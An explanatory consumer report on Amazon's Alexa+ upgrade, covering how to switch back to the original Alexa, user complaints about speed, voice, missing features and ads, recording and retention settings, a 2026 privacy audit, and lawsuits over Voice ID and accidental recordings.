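Users can apparently still return a device to the original Alexa by saying "End Alexa+", as Amazon told customers on its help page in May 2026. The help page suggests that this works for US members, but the most recent first-hand account doesn't prove it, because Thalberg, who wrote it for mobiFlip in November, was in the German trial.

Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members* warned that Alexa might first promote the upgrade when asked to leave Alexa+, and advised people to keep repeating the request. They can also type it in the Alexa app. Anyone who changes their mind can say "Alexa, enter Alexa+", according to TechRadar's *We're definitely beta testing this technology*.

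Reports differ on how many devices one command changes. PiunikaWeb wrote that people had to give the command once per device, while Make Tech Easier wrote that it changed every device on the account. A member with several Echo speakers may need to check each one.

Follow-Up Mode lets people make another request without repeating the wake word. Amazon turns it on when someone joins Alexa+ and does not turn it off when they leave. A person who never used it before the upgrade could therefore return to the original Alexa and find that their Echo still listens for another request after it answers. They can turn the setting off by saying "turn off Follow-Up Mode".

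Amazon could eventually remove the option to return to the original Alexa. But the original Alexa is unlikely to disappear soon, because Amazon still has to run it for Echo owners without Prime and for devices too old for Alexa+.

### What people complained about

Members raised several different problems in December and January:

- **Speed.** Replies took longer, and some people had trouble with basic requests such as Christmas songs.
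- **Voice.** TechRadar mentioned a "Valley Girl" cadence, and one Reddit user wrote "I don't want an assistant with attitude". PiunikaWeb reported that choosing another voice helped considerably.
- **Missing functions.** Alexa+ couldn't read Kindle books aloud for some users, which matters most to people who rely on that because of a disability. Some skills had stopped working, and some routines needed repair.
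- **Advertising.** Several people saw more of it.
- **Consent.** For some this was the main complaint. "It's all the non-consent that’s bothering me right now," wrote a user quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*.

The complaints about speed and music fit what reviewers found in their own homes. It is less clear how many functions are still missing, because most of these reports are almost a year old and Amazon has updated Alexa+ several times.

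With the original Alexa, people can turn on a setting that lets them delete their voice history by saying, for example, "Delete everything I said today". But Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* states that voice requests can't delete the history with Alexa+. People have to use the app or the privacy website instead.

Alexa+ also had defenders. One user quoted by TechRadar wrote, "I can finally get answers to questions". Another had a German pancake recipe open and asked how much flour it needed and which ingredients were left, and Alexa+ was able to answer. A third used it as an assistant in an art studio.

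People who liked Alexa+ often praised its smart home control, even though broken routines were a common complaint. Both accounts could be accurate, since being able to describe a new routine in ordinary words makes setup easier, but people who already have many routines mainly notice when one stops working.

### More advertising after upgrading, or after going back

Users disagreed about which version of Alexa has more ads. A Make Tech Easier writer saw more with Alexa+, and the increase went away after switching back to the original Alexa. But a user quoted by Android Authority reported being "flooded by ads" after returning to the original, and went back to Alexa+.

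These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Amazon may show different amounts of advertising to different people. The devices may have differed too, since an Echo Show can display ads and an Echo Dot can only play them as audio. People also pay more attention just after a change, and they may disagree about whether something like a suggestion to try a new feature is an ad.

Another user told Android Authority's readers that switching the device's language to Canadian English stopped the ads. This is one person's claim, but if true, it would suggest that Amazon varies advertising by language or country.

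An owner could test the difference at home by using each version on the same Echo Show for a couple of weeks, keeping their habits the same and counting the ads. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

Members can't turn advertising off completely. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describes a setting that stops "interest-based" ads, which Amazon chooses according to what a person does. For example, someone who orders paper towels might then see ads for cleaning products. People who use the setting still get other ads. It doesn't cover Amazon Music or Fire TV, even when people control them through Alexa.

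A separate setting covers targeted ads from outside companies. Amazon gives radio providers and skill developers an advertising ID, a code that stands for a customer without naming them. Each company gets a different code for each of the customer's devices. Customers can reset the codes and tell the companies not to use them for targeted ads, but Amazon leaves it to the companies to comply.

### What forum posts can and cannot show

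Forum posts can show that a problem exists. If several people independently report that Alexa+ won't read their Kindle books, the feature is probably missing for at least some accounts, and anyone with an Echo and a Kindle book can test this.

Forum posts can't show how common a problem is, because almost no one who uses Alexa writes about it. Suppose Amazon upgraded 10 million people. If 1% of them disliked the change and 1 in 100 of those posted about it, there would be 1,000 complaints. There would also be 1,000 if half disliked it but only 1 in 5,000 of those posted.

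Annoyed users are more likely to post than contented ones, and some Reddit users blamed the site's negativity for how bad Alexa+ looked there. But people who care enough to join an Echo forum may be better than average at getting the devices to work, so problems could be worse among everyone else.

TechRadar, Android Authority and Thurrott all credited The Verge with spotting the upgrades and drew on some of the same Reddit discussions, so their articles amount to one body of evidence. Thalberg and the Make Tech Easier writer are more useful as witnesses because each described their own devices.

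### The recording setting that Amazon ended in March 2025

On 28 March 2025, three days before Early Access to Alexa+ began, Amazon removed a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". With the setting on, an Echo processed spoken commands itself and sent no audio to Amazon. The setting was available in the US on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, according to CGTN's *Amazon scraps Alexa privacy option for AI upgrade, raising concerns*.

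Amazon said it needed cloud processing for Alexa+, whose models are too large to run on a speaker. It also said that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting. It moved those customers to "Don't save recordings", which deletes the audio after processing. Critics replied that Amazon had buried the setting in menus and hardly publicised it.

The critics have a point. The percentage may also understate how often customers chose the setting when they could, because most didn't own one of the three models that offered it. If Amazon counted all Alexa customers, and if 1 in 20 of them had a suitable device, then 0.03% of the total would be 0.6% of those who had the choice, which is still very few.

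Amazon's reason also explains only part of the change. Alexa+ needs the cloud, but owners of these three models lost the setting even if they kept the original Alexa, which could already handle their commands on the device. Perhaps Amazon didn't want to maintain a separate system for so few people.

Kathy Reid, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, saw a commercial motive. According to Reid, in *Amazon quietly disables two key privacy features in its Alexa speakers*, an assistant that books things for people needs to know each person's preferences, and recordings help Amazon match those preferences to the right member of a household. In early 2025, she expected service companies to pay Amazon for the customers Alexa+ sends them, but she gave no evidence that such payments had begun.

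Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, saw transparency as the main problem. He accepted that Echo devices lack the power to run large models, but said in WashU's *How Alexa is listening* that such an assistant could be built more privately, citing Apple, which is more selective about what it sends to the cloud. Iqbal has studied how Amazon uses smart speaker requests to work out people's interests and target ads at them.

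Some Echo devices can still carry out a few commands, such as turning on a light, without an internet connection. The audio no longer stays at home, though, because the Echo sends the recording to Amazon once the connection returns.

### What "Don't save recordings" turns off

People can still choose how long Amazon keeps what they say. The table shows the options listed in Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* as of 30 October 2026, and the default found in the audit described below.

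| Choice | Voice recordings | Transcripts and typed requests | Voice ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Kept until the customer deletes them | The same | Works |
| Delete after 18 months | Deleted 18 months after the last request in a chat | The same | May stop working |
| Delete after 3 months | Deleted 3 months after the last request in a chat | The same | May stop working |
| Don't save recordings | Deleted after processing, along with all older ones | Deleted 30 days after the last request in a chat | Deleted |

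Voice ID distinguishes members of a household by their voices. Without it, Alexa can't identify whose calendar to read when someone asks "what do I have today?" Before March 2025, people could keep Voice ID even if they chose not to save recordings.

Losing voice ID can also affect children. When Alexa recognises the voice of a child with a voice ID, it uses Amazon Kids, the version with parental controls. If it doesn't recognise the child, the controls don't apply. Parents who choose not to save recordings can avoid this by turning on Amazon Kids for the whole device in the child's room.

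Even when users choose "Don't save recordings", Amazon still receives every recording and keeps a written transcript for a month. For most requests, the transcript reveals nearly as much as the audio. Users can delete transcripts sooner, but only manually.

Deletion has other limits:

- Amazon may keep text and summaries it has taken from a document, even after the customer deletes the document.
- When someone reports a problem with a reply, Amazon keeps a copy of the related text.
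- Skill developers keep whatever they received, although they never get the recordings.
- A model that Amazon has already trained on a person's data stays in use.

Alexa+ also makes accidental recordings somewhat more likely. Amazon calls it a "false wake" when an Echo mistakes another sound, such as the name Alex, for the wake word. Amazon's cloud computers then check the audio again and stop processing it if they don't detect the word. That check can't work in the same way for Follow Up Mode, because a follow-up request has no wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may treat a remark to someone else in the room as a request.

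An Echo shows a light when it is sending audio, and people can also set it to play a tone. The surest protection is the button that cuts power to the microphones, but pressing it also prevents people from talking to Alexa.

### The 2026 privacy audit

De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, compared the privacy settings of Google Home, Alexa and Siri. They work at Vancouver Island University in Canada and were mainly interested in young users. Their audit had three parts:

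1. Three evaluators scored each assistant's privacy settings on seven points, such as how easy they were to find and whether the system confirmed a change. Each point was worth 0 to 2, for a maximum of 14.
2. The evaluators then scored it against the ten principles of PIPEDA, Canada's main privacy law for businesses, for a maximum of 20.
3. Three people aged 18 to 24 tried four tasks on each assistant. They turned off voice history, looked for information on data sharing, deleted old commands and checked that a change had taken effect.

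The combined score is the average of the first two parts, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The last row is the sum of the average times for the four tasks.

| Measure | Google Home | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy settings, out of 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Canadian privacy principles, out of 20 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Combined score, out of 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Total time for the four tasks | 320 seconds | 211 seconds | 400 seconds |

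Alexa came last overall, but only two points out of 34 behind Google Home. The evaluators discussed their scores until they agreed and didn't calculate how often they had agreed beforehand, so a different team could easily have reversed the order of those two.

The participants rated Alexa the easiest to use for all four tasks. They also finished fastest with Alexa on every task except turning off voice history, which took them 103 seconds on average, compared with 95 for Google Home. These times are imprecise because there were only three participants.

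Turning off voice history on Alexa could take up to 36 hours to take effect, and Amazon might still save recordings during that time. Participants found the delay confusing, and De Clark and colleagues thought it undermined participants' confidence that the setting worked.

The researchers also found that Amazon kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the customer deleted them or set an automatic limit. They called Alexa's data retention opaque but gave it full marks for openness, which they defined as having a privacy policy that is easy to find and understand. These judgements are hard to reconcile, but the policy may be clear while the settings menu gives too little of the same information.

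De Clark and colleagues audited the original Alexa. They tested a third-generation Echo Dot with Canadian settings in September and October 2025, before Early Access to Alexa+ began in Canada on 20 November. Amazon now publishes one set of retention rules for both assistants, so the finding about indefinite storage probably applies to Alexa+ too. The ease ratings may not apply, and the researchers couldn't assess the new kinds of information that people can give Alexa+.

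### What Alexa+ can draw on

Alexa+ can use much more than recordings. Customers have to connect or share some of these sources themselves, while Amazon already holds others:

- **Calendars and email.** When someone links an email account, Amazon stores content from the messages, such as contacts and upcoming events.
- **Documents and photos.** Amazon extracts the text, or writes descriptions of the images, and stores both.
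- **Notes.** These are things a person has asked Alexa+ to remember. Anyone who uses the household's devices may be able to hear them.
- **Linked accounts.** Uber and Grubhub are examples.
- **Smart home devices.** Amazon may receive a new thermostat setting even when someone changes it by hand.
- **Cameras.** An Echo with a camera tells Amazon's computers when it detects a person nearby, and can recognise faces if people set this up. Amazon also promotes the use of Alexa+ with Ring cameras to warn of unusual patterns.
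- **Purchases and listening.** Amazon uses orders and music history for recommendations.

The latest addition is Bee, Amazon's line of small devices that people wear or attach to a phone to summarise their conversations. On 15 October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that owners could connect Bee to Alexa+ and ask an Echo for a summary of a meeting or the name of a book a friend had recommended. Bee deletes the audio as soon as it has processed it but keeps the summary, so the friend's words could reach Alexa+ even if the friend has never used the assistant. For calls, Bee prompts its owner to get the other people's permission.

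Alexa+ may also give skill developers information from a user's earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, someone who has talked to Alexa about beaches and snorkelling gear asks a music skill for a holiday playlist. Alexa may send the skill's developer details of those conversations so that the playlist suits the trip. This probably improves the playlist, but few people would expect a music company to receive them.

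### Who can read or listen to the requests

Amazon employees can read a customer's history. After Pogue's test, Amazon engineers read his with his permission, and he concluded that "they can see your data if they want to".

His experience shows that the records exist in a form staff can read and link to a customer. It isn't evidence that anyone reads them without permission, beyond the review Amazon discloses. He contrasted Alexa+ with Siri, saying that not even Apple could access Siri requests. The audit supports a weaker version of that claim. According to De Clark and colleagues, Apple stores Siri transcripts in the cloud, but under a changing code that it later separates from the requests.

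Under Amazon's policy, people routinely review what the company calls "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions, for instance to check whether the assistant mistook "Austin" for "Boston." Amazon gives no number for the sample, but with hundreds of millions of devices, even a tiny share could be a lot of conversations.

Amazon workers used to have wider access to user data. Gizmodo reported that for years Amazon's default setting gave them access, and that some could listen to Alexa recordings.

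Amazon also uses requests to train its models. Under "Manage Your Alexa Data" in the app's privacy menu, customers can limit whether their voice recordings are used to improve Amazon's services. Amazon describes this control only for recordings, so it may not cover transcripts or what customers type.

### Children's recordings and the 2023 penalty

In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million in a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. Reid describes the payment as a penalty for illegally keeping children's voice recordings. The case was about the original Alexa.

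Amazon said in its response to the settlement that it had worked with the commission before launching Amazon Kids on Alexa. It also said that parents had to give consent and could decide how long Amazon kept the recordings.

Amazon's current policy still lets it keep children's recordings and train its models on them. Amazon says keeping the recordings allows parents to review them. It promises not to sell children's personal information for advertising, and it removes a child's profile after 18 months without activity unless the parent opts out.

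A child who talks to an ordinary Echo gets the adult version of Alexa if the parents haven't turned on Amazon Kids and Alexa doesn't recognise the child's voice. Two reviewers reported that Alexa+ understood small children unusually well, so children may use it more than they used the old Alexa.

### Lawsuits over Alexa recordings

No lawsuit or official inquiry seems to be mainly about Alexa+. Two older cases about the original Alexa are relevant because Alexa+ also has wake words and Voice ID.

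The older of the two lawsuits, *Wilcosky v. Amazon.com*, began in Illinois in 2019. The plaintiffs allege that Amazon used Voice ID to make voiceprints of people without the written notice and consent required by the state's biometric privacy law. Amazon denies this. On 6 November 2025, a federal judge certified a class, allowing a few people to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. *Amazon Alexa Users Win Cert. Of 1.2M-Member BIPA Class* (Varona, 2025) puts the size of the class at roughly 1.2 million.

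The law allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If a court found one negligent violation per class member, damages would total $1.2 billion. No court has found Amazon liable, and settlements are usually much smaller than the theoretical maximum. In March 2026, an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the class. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) reports that a first attempt at mediation failed in February and that the two sides planned a second for 29 October.

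The other case, in Seattle, is about false wakes, and Amazon has won most of it. The plaintiffs argued that Amazon had deceived customers by not telling them that Echo devices could record by accident or that it kept those recordings. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reported that Judge Robert Lasnik let Alexa users sue as a class under Washington's consumer protection law in July 2025. He ended those class claims in his *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) of 31 March, after finding that Amazon had disclosed that the devices could activate by accident.

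Some individual wiretapping claims survived, according to Top Class Actions (2026). The claimants had not registered an Alexa device themselves. Unlike the owner, guests and relatives may be recorded without having seen Amazon's terms.

A newer Illinois complaint, *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), filed on 12 May, also concerns biometric privacy and voice processing. The plaintiffs point out that Amazon uses the Illinois law's term "voiceprint" in documents for its business customers and requires some of those customers to comply with that law.
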